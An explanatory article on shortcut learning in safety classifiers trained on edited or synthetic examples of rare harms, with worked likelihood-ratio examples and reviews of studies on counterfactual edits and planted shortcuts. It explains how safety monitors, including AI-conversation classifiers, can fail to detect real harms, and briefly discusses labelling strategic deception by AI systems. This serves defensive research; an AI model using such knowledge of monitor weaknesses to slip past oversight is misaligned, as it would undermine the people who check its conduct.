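# Shortcut learning in safety classifiers trained on synthetic examples of rare harms

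## Why classifiers for rare harms are trained on edited data

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores data, such as photographs, messages or computer logs, by how likely it is to be harmful. Developers usually train one on many examples labelled as the harm (positives) and many labelled as not the harm (negatives). For some harms they cannot get positives, because the material is illegal to hold or secret, or because the event has almost never occurred. They therefore train on positives they make themselves, often by altering harmless data from a related subject. The classifier may then learn to recognise the alteration and learn little or nothing about the harm, a problem called shortcut learning.

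### What the classifiers do

Online platforms scan uploads for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Their most established tool is hash matching, in which software computes a fingerprint of each file and looks it up in a list of fingerprints from confirmed abuse images. Sexton (2026) notes in *Separating fact from fiction* that some versions still find a match after someone has cropped or resized the picture. But the list only covers images that someone has already found. *Understanding CSAM detection*, an explainer from the Tech Coalition, an industry association, gives this as the reason companies add classifiers, which can detect images nobody has catalogued. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds both kinds of tool, describes how classifiers are used to prioritise material, since there are far more uploads than human moderators could review.

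AI developers run classifiers over conversations with their models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small AI systems that check requests to Claude Fable 5, and its answers, for dangerous biology. When one of them flags an exchange, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological skill. At launch the company blocked nearly all biology questions, but an update in August 2026 cut the diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Every such system trades missed harms against false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which covers cybersecurity, explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably benign, as a margin of safety. Checking every message also takes computing power, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a first stage that uses little of it to screen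 all traffic and passes on only the suspicious exchanges.

### Why real positives are missing

Abuse imagery is the clearest example of material that is illegal to possess. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) says that only trained law-enforcement agents may access it, and that there are further limits on training models with it even where the police hold the files. A few hotlines also assess it, including Sexton's employer, the Internet Watch Foundation. For nuclear weapons, the barrier is that some information is classified. When Anthropic worked with a US government agency to build a classifier for nuclear-related conversations, the agency had to keep part of what it knew secret.

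Insider threats are employees who steal from or sabotage their own organisation. The evidence is in company logs of emails, logins and file access, which companies rarely release because of privacy. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, list the substitutes researchers have used. One widely used dataset, CERT, comes from simulated employees whose behaviour is rule-based and repetitive. Another, TWOS, records a five-day contest among six teams of students.

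Sometimes collecting the data would itself hurt someone. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a study of how users and AI assistants ascribe minds to each other, included an assistant instructed to flatter the user and not to suggest human or professional help. The researchers could not expose a distressed person to it, so language models played both sides. A developer who wanted real positives of that kind of conversation to train a detector would face the same barrier, though the study itself was not building one. Simulated conversations can still be hard on staff. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), which tested a companion chatbot with scripted personas on topics such as self-harm, reports regular check-ins and optional rotation for the people who handled the transcripts.

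Some harms have hardly ever occurred, at least in a form anyone could label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) looked for examples of strategic deception and argued that researchers lacked ones they could label with confidence. Strategic deception means that an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice does mislead them, but it may be acting on a trained reflex, without any aim. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. Ordinary bad behaviour can also become scarce. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out that the better safety training works, the fewer natural violations remain to train a detector on.

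Police forces hold abuse imagery and companies hold their own logs, so a developer who partners with them can at least test a finished classifier on real examples. This isn't possible for an event that has never happened, because no real examples exist.

### The usual process

Airport baggage screening is a convenient example because most of it is public. Prohibited items are rare in real bags, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2019) describes the difficulty of collecting enough scans of them in varied poses and sizes.

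1. The developers choose real, harmless data from a related subject. Here that means scans of ordinary luggage.
2. They edit it to resemble the harm. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016), a review, describes threat image projection, in which software takes a threat from a database and inserts it into a benign scan. One method multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. The multiplication follows the physics: if each pixel records the fraction of the beam that gets through, two objects in the same path let through the product of their fractions.
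3. They label the result positive because of how they made it. Nobody has to look at the example and recognise the harm.
4. They add unedited data from the same source as negatives.
5. They train the classifier to separate the two groups.
6. They test it on examples they held back from training. These came out of the same process, so they form a synthetic test set.

Projects use edited data differently. *Suppressing Background Radiation Using Poisson Principal Component Analysis* (2016) trained its detectors only on about 1,000 readings of ordinary background radiation. The researchers used edited positives only for testing, and made them by taking harmless readings and adding the extra counts that a hypothetical source would produce.

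Baggage scanning is also an easy case, because developers know what a knife looks like on a scan. When developers are not allowed to look at examples of the harm, or none exist, they have to guess in the second step what it looks like, and the label in the third step depends on that guess.

### Edited positives and generated ones

Unlike edited positives, other synthetic positives don't start from a real example. Chimera's logs come from a simulated company in which AI agents play the employees, some of them malicious. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) also simulates a company, but a fixed program determines the events and language models only write the surrounding prose. Developers often generate synthetic conversations from written rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) first sets out a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden uses, then generates harmful and benign examples for each rule, including benign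 ones similar to the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary.

The boundary between edited and fully synthetic data is not always sharp. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) uses a generative model to paint a prohibited item into a marked region of a real scan. The scan still counts as edited because the bag is real and only the item is generated.

Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that the soundness of the assumptions behind synthetic data matters at least as much as the amount of real data in it. A simulation of a game with known rules can be reliable with almost no collected data, while a dataset built directly on real records can mislead if the assumptions are bad. They sort synthetic data into three types: transformed data, which alters collected data while preserving chosen statistics; augmented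 data, which adds to a collected dataset based on assumptions about the world; and simulated data, which rests almost wholly on such assumptions. Edited positives fit best under augmented data, so being mostly genuine does not by itself make them more trustworthy.

Generating examples also changes where shortcuts can appear. If one model writes both the positives and the negatives, the classifier cannot separate them by which ones were edited, but if only the positives are synthetic, it can again separate them by how they were produced. Deshpande and colleagues used only synthetic positives. They replaced the real violations in existing datasets with text from a model whose internal activations they had pushed towards a harm such as toxicity, and kept the original harmless examples. They tracked response length because a detector could use it as a shortcut.

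### Shortcuts

Suppose a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass. It can do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Grass is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the classifier.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by the tests each rule passes. Some rules fail even on the training examples. Others fit those examples but fail on new ones from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut rule passes both tests and fails only when conditions change, whereas the intended rule keeps working. A held-out test from the same source can therefore catch overfitting but not a shortcut. If the cows in the training photos stand on grass, so do the cows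 in the held-out photos. A bigger dataset doesn't solve this by itself. Geirhos and colleagues found shortcut opportunities in very large datasets, and ten times as many positives from the same editing tool would have the same flaw.

A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The token was unrelated to the patient's lungs. Edited data poses a similar problem because making an example can leave detectable traces, such as a blending edge around a pasted object, a typical length, or phrasing that a model often produces.

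Let *Y* be 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and let *E* be 1 when an example contains an editing trace and 0 otherwise. In the extreme case, every edit leaves a trace and the developers edit only the positives, so *E* = *Y* throughout the training data and the synthetic test set. The rule "flag whatever has *E* = 1" classifies both sets perfectly. But real positives never went through the editing tool, so they have *E* = 0 and the rule misses all of them.

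This does not show that any actual classifier relies on traces of the editing. A rule about the harm could fit the same data equally well, and a classifier can rely on a mixture of the two. According to Geirhos and colleagues, which rule a network learns depends on what is easiest for it to learn, given its architecture, data and training method. Traces of editing are therefore more worrying when they are obvious and the harm is subtle.

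### Measuring a classifier

Recall is the share of true positives that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true positives, and unlike the other two it depends on how common the harm is. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and harmful share *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

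A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 99% on a test set that is half positives. In a million uploads of which 100 are harmful, it catches 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,999 others, so its precision falls to about 0.9%. Some builders of synthetic data allow for how rare the harm is. OrgForge-IT cites a set of generated logs with threats at a rate of 1%, chosen to match real workplaces. At that rate, the same classifier would have a precision of about 48%.

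All three numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. On its synthetic test set, the trace-following rule above would have perfect recall, no false positives and an AUROC of 100%, but its recall in use would be zero.

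Of the four metrics, only the false-positive rate can be measured without real examples of the harm. Measuring recall and AUROC requires a set of those examples, and measuring precision requires someone who can judge whether a flagged item is one.

### Three views of the problem

One view is that classifiers trained on edited positives learn to detect traces of the editing, so their good scores are weak evidence that they can detect the harm. Another is that well-made edits do teach the harm, especially in matched pairs such as those in *SafetyPairs* (2025), where a harmful and a harmless image differ only in the harm. Defenders of proxy tasks would rather avoid synthetic positives and train on a related task with lawful data, such as estimating age or recognising indoor scenes.

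Much of the disagreement is over factual questions, such as whether a classifier relies on the trace left by editing when it could have learned the harm, and whether scores on a synthetic test set carry over to real cases. Even a developer who expects classifiers to rely on the trace may defend edited positives if the trace can be neutralised, for example with control edits, which apply the same tool to an example and leave it harmless. Two further questions are whether the trace can be neutralised and how to measure a classifier's performance when there are few or no real positives.

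## The case that classifiers learn the traces of editing

A classifier is trained only to separate examples labelled positive from those labelled negative. Any difference between the two groups will help it do this, whether or not it relates to harm, and that includes traces of editing. Sceptics of using edited examples as positives argue that these traces are often the easiest difference to find and the most reliable. If so, a classifier that learns them has correctly solved the task its developers actually set.

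### What the ideal classifier computes

Imagine a classifier with unlimited training data that can represent any rule. Developers usually train with log loss, which charges the network the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The score with the lowest expected loss is the true share of positives among training examples that look like *x*. When the two classes are the same size, Bayes' rule gives this share as

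P(positive | *x*) = *r*(*x*) / (1 + *r*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) = p(*x* | edited positive) / p(*x* | real negative).

The ratio *r*(*x*) is how often the editing process produces an example like *x*, divided by how often such an example appears among the real negatives. The ideal classifier flags *x* when this ratio is above 1.

The developers would rather have p(*x* | real harm) in the numerator, but they have no real examples to estimate it from. Putting edited positives there lets the trace in. Suppose *x* consists of a harm cue *h* and a trace *t*, and the two are independent within each class. The ratio then splits into two factors:

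*r*(*x*) = [p(*h* | edited positive) / p(*h* | real negative)] × [p(*t* | edited positive) / p(*t* | real negative)].

The editing trace affects the classifier's prediction in the same way as the harm cue, and the factor further from 1 has the larger effect. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, similarly defines a data artifact as an attribute that changes the probability of a label in the training data. A genuine harm cue also fits this definition. Identifying the artifact therefore requires someone who knows what the harm is, because the statistics of the training set don't distinguish the two.

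### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harm cue appears in 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. Finding the cue multiplies the odds of a positive by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If an editing trace appears in 98% of edited positives and 2% of negatives, finding it multiplies the odds by 49. A missing harm cue multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, or about 1/9.5, and a missing trace multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, or 1/49.

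The table shows all four combinations. In its last column, real harms are assumed to contain the harm cue as often as the edited positives do, but to contain the trace only at the background rate of 2%.

| Harm cue | Trace | Share of edited positives | Share of real negatives | Ratio | Best decision | Share of real harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 88.2% | 0.1% | 882 | Flag | 1.8% |
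| Absent | Present | 9.8% | 1.9% | 5.2 | Flag | 0.2% |
| Present | Absent | 1.8% | 4.9% | 0.37 | Pass | 88.2% |
| Absent | Absent | 0.2% | 93.1% | 0.002 | Pass | 9.8% |

The best rule follows the trace in every row. When the harm cue is present and the trace is missing, 18 × 1/49 is less than 1, so the classifier lets the example through. On a synthetic test set, this rule has 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, so it is 98% accurate. A rule that followed only the harm cue would be 92.5% accurate, so a developer comparing the two on that test set would pick the one that follows the trace.

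In use, the trace rule catches 2% of real harms and flags 2% of harmless examples, so it does no better than flagging items at random. Most real harms have the harm cue and no trace (the third row), a combination found in only 1.8% of the edited positives.

The collapse is sensitive to the numbers. If fewer than about 94.6% of edited positives had the trace, a missing trace would no longer outweigh a harm cue. The best rule would then flag anything with the trace or the harm cue and catch about 90% of real harms. Even with the original numbers, the ideal classifier scores untraced examples higher when they have the harm cue. Its AUROC on real harms would be about 91%, and a lower threshold would bring recall back to 90%.

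But a developer without real positives has no reason to lower the threshold. On the synthetic test set, lowering it would raise recall from 98% to 99.8% and false positives from 2% to 6.9%. The rarity of the harm is a reason to raise the threshold instead. If 1% of the items in use were harmful, a developer who corrected for that would flag only items with a ratio above 99. Only the first row qualifies, and it contains 1.8% of real harms.

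### Why networks rely on the easier cue

A trained network's scores may contain no information about harm, even though the ideal classifier's do, because networks tend to learn simple rules and no others. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph. In one class the digit was always a zero and the photograph a car, and in the other the digit was a one and the photograph a truck. A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy, yet four standard image networks trained on the full pictures used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between the classes hardly changed these networks' scores, but shuffling the digits left them unable to tell the classes apart.

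In another experiment, Shah and colleagues created numerical data in which one feature predicted the label 95% of the time using a straight-line boundary, while several others predicted it perfectly but needed a boundary with many bends. The networks relied on the first feature and scored about 95%. After the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the others and scored 100%. In the worked example, a network that behaved this way would respond only to the trace, and its AUROC on real harms would fall from 91% to 50%.

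These datasets had cleanly separated features, and the researchers only conjecture that the results hold more widely. They also assume that shortcuts are usually the simpler features.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Their images contained a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label 90% of the time. A standard image network relied more on whichever shape was larger, and when the difference in size was big enough, it did so even if the larger shape's colour was the worse predictor. They measured this bias against the statistically best rule, so it exceeds what the data justify. Linear models showed little of it, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it stronger.

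Size matters for edited pictures because a tool that redraws a whole image can leave a trace in every pixel, while the harm may occupy one corner. The trace also doesn't have to be visible to a person for a classifier to learn it. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) generated artificial images in which one class used only a single band of spatial frequencies, which they varied from broad gradients to very fine detail. The network learned that class first, even when its band was the finest, because the order of learning depended on how well the band separated the classes.

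### Whether more data helps

Developers might hope to fix the problem by making more positives. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when that works. They treat learning as compression, where a rule has a fixed cost, the bits needed to describe it, and a running cost, the extra bits needed for each label because the rule predicts imperfectly. With *N* training examples, the total is

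cost = *L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the length of the rule and *D* its extra cost per label. A network should move from a simple rule 1 to a more complex and more accurate rule 2 once *N* exceeds (*L*₂ − *L*₁)/(*D*₁ − *D*₂).

More data therefore helps if the genuine feature predicts better and the shortcut is only simpler. If an unreliable cue predicts best, more data moves the network towards it. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on handwritten digits, using colour as the simple shortcut and a set of watermarks as the complex but highly predictive one. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate feature, whereas real networks blend features and shift between them gradually.

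The worked example is a bad case on this account, because the trace is the better predictor and may also be the simpler one. With balanced classes, each label has one bit of uncertainty. The harm cue alone reduces this to about 0.38 bits, the trace alone to 0.14, and both together to 0.08. Learning the harm cue therefore reduces uncertainty by 0.62 bits per example when there is no trace, but by only 0.06 once the network has learned the trace, which is about 90% less. A large enough dataset might make the harm cue worth learning anyway, but the resulting rule would still follow the trace in every case.

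Another response is to change the type of classifier. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a generative model of each class and assigned each example to the class whose model gave it the highest probability. These classifiers have to account for all the features of an example, and they relied less on shortcuts than ordinary classifiers did on standard image and text benchmarks. This approach may correct the excess reliance that Hermann and colleagues measured, but it can't remove the reliance that the training data justify, because a perfect generative classifier would compute the same ratio *r*(*x*) and follow the trace in the same four rows.

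### Why equal test scores can hide different rules

In the worked example the two rules have different scores, but two rules can also tie, in which case their test set scores can't be used to choose between them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but may behave very differently on data from other sources. In their experiments, networks that differed only in their random seed had nearly the same test scores but behaved differently when conditions changed.

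They distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the best-scoring rule has to use the unreliable feature. The worked example is structural, so a developer who improves the training or searches harder for the best model will still get a classifier that relies on the trace. In an underspecified case, a rule about the harm scores just as well on the test, so the developer needs some other reason to prefer it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude more generally that developers cannot use accuracy on the training source to identify the model that will generalise unless they add assumptions. For a rare harm, the missing assumption is usually about what real cases look like, which the developer doesn't know.

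A second synthetic test set may not reveal the shortcut either. Wang and colleagues found that networks could falsely appear to generalise when a new set of images happened to contain the same shortcut features. Positives edited with a different tool carry the same risk if the two tools leave similar traces.

A classifier can score higher on synthetic examples than on real ones without having learned the traces of editing. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested classifiers of trauma images on generated pictures and matched real ones. Recall was between 11% and 45% higher on the generated pictures, depending on how the researchers made them. The paper's explanation is that generated images tend to show simplified, typical cases.

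### Shortcuts planted in text

Researchers can plant a shortcut in training data to see how much of it is needed to change a model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this with film reviews. They took about 25,000 training reviews, half positive and half negative, and cut each to two sentences. In a small share of them, they replaced an actor's name so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. To test the model, they put the names in reviews of the opposite kind, for instance the "positive" actor in a negative review.

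When the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training data, accuracy on such reviews was 33 percentage points lower than on the same reviews with their original names. At 1%, the model almost always predicted the sentiment associated with the name. Across four pairs of actors, it correctly classified only 1% to 7% of negative reviews that mentioned the "positive" actor.

At 0.1%, which is about 25 reviews, accuracy on these negative reviews fell by about 15 points for two of the four pairs and by less than one point for the other two. At the same frequency, even a name that matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average.

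To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers ran it on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a neutral name, then copied internal activations from one run to the other to see which ones changed the answer. An early layer retrieved information about the name. A few attention heads near the end of the network, components that move information between words, used this information to push the output towards a label. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the network effectively determines the label before it has processed the whole review. Switching off the responsible heads cut the average loss from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point.

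An editing trace would be far more common than these names, marking about half of the training set in the worked example. Most of the film reviews had no planted name, so GPT-2 still had to learn something about sentiment, and with names in 0.3% of the data it classified 77% of the original reviews correctly. If nearly all edited positives carry the trace, the classifier has almost no positives without it from which to learn the harm itself. But the study covers only one small model and one kind of shortcut, and a name is a much more distinct signal than many traces would be.

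Writing style is closer to the traces that language models leave. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, had a language model rewrite texts in a formal or casual style and tied the style to the label. When they reversed this link in the test data, the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, fell from 89% to 30% on an emotion-classification task. The larger Llama models were usually less affected but still lost accuracy. Greater size did not always help, since the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 lost more accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter version on restaurant and business reviews. All of these models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

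### How labelling by origin adds errors

Developers usually label an example harmful because it was edited to be harmful, which assumes that every edit succeeded. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *ShieldCLIP* for ViSUv2, a dataset that pairs 195,000 real captioned photographs with generated counterparts. For each counterpart, a language model rewrote the harmless caption around a harmful concept, and an image generator made a picture from the new caption. A caption about fraud might produce only a picture of an ordinary office.

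Automatic classifiers labelled each generated caption and image separately. Both were unsafe in 52.3% of pairs. In 30.5% only the caption was unsafe, in 8.4% only the image was, and in 8.8% neither was. Labelling every generated caption and image as unsafe would therefore have mislabelled about 39% of the images and 17% of the captions, leaving 47.7% of the pairs with at least one wrong label. These figures are approximate, because human reviewers agreed with the automatic labels for 86% of captions and 81% of images in a sample of 1,000 pairs.

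Errors of this kind do more damage than random ones because the mislabelled examples still went through the generator and carry its traces. Suppose 39% of the edited positives in the worked example were really harmless. The harm cue would then appear in about 57% of positives instead of 90%, and its ratio would fall from 18 to about 11, while the trace would keep its ratio of 49. As these errors increase, the label increasingly indicates whether an example was edited rather than whether it is harmful.

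Poppi and colleagues also tested labelling by origin, which meant treating everything generated as unsafe. They were training an encoder, a model that turns pictures and text into numerical vectors for search and image generation, to steer unsafe requests towards safe results. The encoder returned a harmful image first for 14.1% of unsafe text searches when trained this way, and for 3.5% when trained with separate labels for captions and images. The result shows that labelling by origin can hurt training, but because the model was an encoder and not a detector, it doesn't show how much recall a safety classifier would lose.

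The problem is smaller for baggage scans, where the software inserts a known threat and the label is almost certainly right.

### When a trace does no harm

For a classifier that follows the trace alone, recall equals the share of real harms that carry the trace. The worked example set this share at 2%, which is reasonable if real cases never pass through anything like the developers' tool, but not if people commit the harm with similar tools. Fraudsters who write phishing messages with a language model may produce the same phrasing as developers who use one to write training examples. If 98% of real cases carried the trace, the classifier would catch 98% of them for as long as the fraudsters used similar models.

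A trace is also harmless if it is equally common in both classes. Its ratio is then 1 whether it is present or absent, so it drops out of *r*(*x*) and only the harm cue remains. In the worked example, the best rule would then catch 90% of real harms with a 5% false-positive rate, provided the cue was as common in real harms as in the edited ones. Control edits are meant to create this situation.

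The likelihood-ratio argument therefore applies only when the trace separates the training classes, real harms lack the trace, and the trace is at least as easy for the network to learn as the harm. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular detector meets those conditions, and deepfake detectors offer one of the more direct tests.

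## The case that edited pairs teach the harm itself

Supporters of edited data agree that a classifier will use any difference between the two classes, and conclude that developers should control those differences. Suppose an editor takes a harmless message and changes only the words needed to make it harmful. The topic, length, spelling and tone stay the same, so none of them can predict the label, and the classifier has to rely on what changed.

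Every feature the editor leaves alone therefore drops out of the ratio *r*(*x*). The editing trace remains, because the originals don't have it. Researchers with real examples of both classes can balance the trace by editing in both directions, turning some harmful examples harmless and some harmless ones harmful. Developers with no real harmful examples can only edit towards the harm, so they would need control edits to balance the trace.

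### Counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets

Researchers developed the idea mainly on ordinary language tasks. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to revise film reviews so that the sentiment flipped, while changing as little as possible and keeping the text coherent. A dataset that combines originals with edited copies that have the opposite label is called counterfactually augmented data. *SALAD* (2025), a training method for text classifiers, follows the same reasoning but has a language model write the edits.

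Contrast sets apply the idea to testing. Experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer, and researchers check whether the model's answer changes too. If an edit changes a review's correct label but the model gives both versions the original label, it probably relied on something the two versions share.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) use a simple mathematical model to explain why training on such pairs should work. The label *y* is +1 or −1. Genuine features have an average value of *y*μ_r, and unreliable features, which predict the label only in the training data, have an average of *y*μ_s. A linear model trained on the originals uses both. A perfect edit flips the label to −*y* and shifts the genuine features by −2*y*μ_r, so their average becomes −*y*μ_r, which matches the new label.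 The edit leaves the unreliable features unchanged, so they now appear with the opposite label. Across the originals and edited copies, the unreliable features therefore have zero correlation with the label, and the best linear model gives them no weight.

For edited pairs to work, the editor only has to know what the harm is and change all of it. Nobody has to list the unreliable features in advance.

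### When edits remove an artifact

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) examined when small edits remove the link between a single word and a label. They made the strict assumption that in a task requiring real understanding of language, no single word should reveal the answer. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, since the reviewer might be sarcastic. They call a task a competency problem if every feature *x*ᵢ, taken alone, leaves both labels equally likely (p(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5).

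Real datasets depart from this because people favour some combinations of words and labels. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as a person who draws examples from a balanced source and discards those that combine the word with the negative label, with probability *r*ᵢ. For each positive example containing the word, 1 − *r*ᵢ negative ones survive, so the positive share is

p(positive | *x*ᵢ) = 1 / (2 − *r*ᵢ).

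Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it does make the bias easier to detect. Their test uses the z-statistic

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of times the word appears, *p̂* is the share of those appearances that carry a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias. With two balanced classes, a word that goes with the positive label 60% of the time has a *z* of 2 if it appears 100 times and 6 if it appears 900 times.

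They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words failed, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", even with the cut-off set at a *z* of roughly 5 to correct for testing about 28,000 words at once. Models had learned these links between words and labels. When the researchers gave a trained model a single word as input, the words with the highest *z* for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the words with the lowest.

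A safety developer could run the same test, but it would also pick out genuine cues such as slurs, as UNMASK's definition of an artifact does. Someone who understands the harm therefore has to review the list of what it picks out.

To study how editing affects these links, Gardner and colleagues define edit sensitivity, *s*ᵢ, as the probability that an edit changes the label, given that word *i* appears in the edited text. If words, edits and label changes are all independent, the edited examples are free of single-word artifacts only if the original data had none, the editors flip every feature every time, or *s*ᵢ = ½. Flipping every feature would mean adding every missing word to every text, so only *s*ᵢ = ½ is practical, which means about half of the edits should change the label.

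This result is compatible with those on counterfactually augmented data, where every edit flips the label, because the two concern different training sets. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing some word are positive, and the editors never touch that word. If they flip every label, only 20% of the edited copies containing the word are positive, which is just as lopsided, but the originals and copies together are 50% positive. If they flip half of the labels, the copies alone are 50% positive. Developers who start with only harmless examples can use the second approach by making one control edit for every edited positive and training only on the edited examples, all made with the same tool.

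The independence assumptions are very strong, and Gardner and colleagues doubt that human edits to language could ever meet them, because editors use the same words whenever they want to change a label. The researchers therefore treat the result as a guideline and recommend monitoring edits as they come in.

Existing contrast sets fit the guideline fairly well. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median edit sensitivity was 0.43, and almost none of the words in the edited questions had a detectable link to the answer. In the film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals, probably because editors replaced words such as "amazing" with their opposites, so each word stayed with its usual label.

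### Tests on sexism and hate speech

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested edited pairs as training data for detectors of harmful language. They trained some classifiers only on original posts and others on a mix of originals and edits. Crowdworkers made the edits for sexism, and experts made those for hate speech.

There were two test sets, and neither included edited copies from these datasets. The first contained harmful and harmless posts from other sources, all of which mentioned gender or identity groups. The second was HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short cases designed to catch typical mistakes, such as flagging a harmless word that looks like a slur. For sexism, the researchers used only the HateCheck cases about women. The table gives the results for BERT.

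| Task | Test set | Recall, originals only | Recall, with edits | False-positive rate, originals only | False-positive rate, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Posts with identity terms | 56% | 76% | 36% | 43% |
| Hate speech | HateCheck | 65% | 87% | 24% | 8% |
| Sexism | Posts with gender terms | 36% | 67% | 16% | 37% |
| Sexism | HateCheck (women) | 43% | 59% | 32% | 49% |

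Recall rose in every row, on data the editors had never seen, which is good evidence that the pairs taught something about the harm. But in three of the four rows the classifiers also flagged more harmless posts. Lowering the threshold would raise both rates without any learning, so the gap between recall and the false-positive rate is a better measure. It widened from 20 points to 33 for hate speech in real posts and from 20 to 30 for sexism. On the HateCheck cases about women it stayed at about 10, so the edits seem only to have made that classifier more likely to flag text, whether harmful or not.

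The sexism dataset contains only edits from sexist to non-sexist, and the editors often made them by deleting a gendered word. A classifier trained on these pairs can learn to treat the gendered word as the sign of sexism. It will then flag harmless posts that mention women, including posts in which someone reports sexism they have faced. The pairs held everything else constant, as the theory requires, and the classifier learned what the editors had changed, but that was only part of what makes a post sexist.

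The pattern in hate speech supports this explanation. Over half of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, and the classifier trained on them learned to pass sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the original classifier had flagged. Sen and colleagues trained separate classifiers on different kinds of edit. Those trained only on edits to the core of the harm, such as identity terms, had high false-positive rates on HateCheck. Adding more general edits, such as inserting a negation, lowered the rate for hate speech without reducing overall accuracy.

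### Human edits and model edits

Human editing is slow and, for many harms, unpleasant or illegal. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with edits by the language models Polyjuice, Flan-T5 and the ChatGPT of that time. They trained classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on HateCheck and datasets from other sources, three for sexism and four for hate speech.

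Human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and model edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits did nearly as well as the human ones, but those of the two smaller models did poorly. Classifiers trained on human edits scored lower than the baseline trained on unedited data when tested on held-out examples from the original source, but higher on nearly all other test data. A developer who used only the held-out examples to choose between the two would have rejected the classifier that generalised better.

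The weaker models often failed to change the label. Two of the researchers checked 300 model edits for each task and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits still fit the original label. ChatGPT did better, with failure rates of 14% and 42%. One Flan-T5 edit changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a generalisation about the sexes. The classifiers had trained on all of these failed edits with the intended label, which is the kind of labelling by origin that Poppi and colleagues found harmful in images.

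ChatGPT succeeded more often than human editors partly because it changed more. It altered about 12 words or word fragments per sexist post and 15 per hate speech post, while human editors altered about 2 and 7. Small edits can leave the harm in place, but large ones also change features that the pair was supposed to hold constant.

Newer methods fail less often but still face this trade-off. *iFlip* (2026) gives a language model feedback on each attempted edit and lets it try again. Across several text tasks, its edits flipped the label nearly twice as often on average as those made in a single attempt, but the edited texts were somewhat less similar to their originals.

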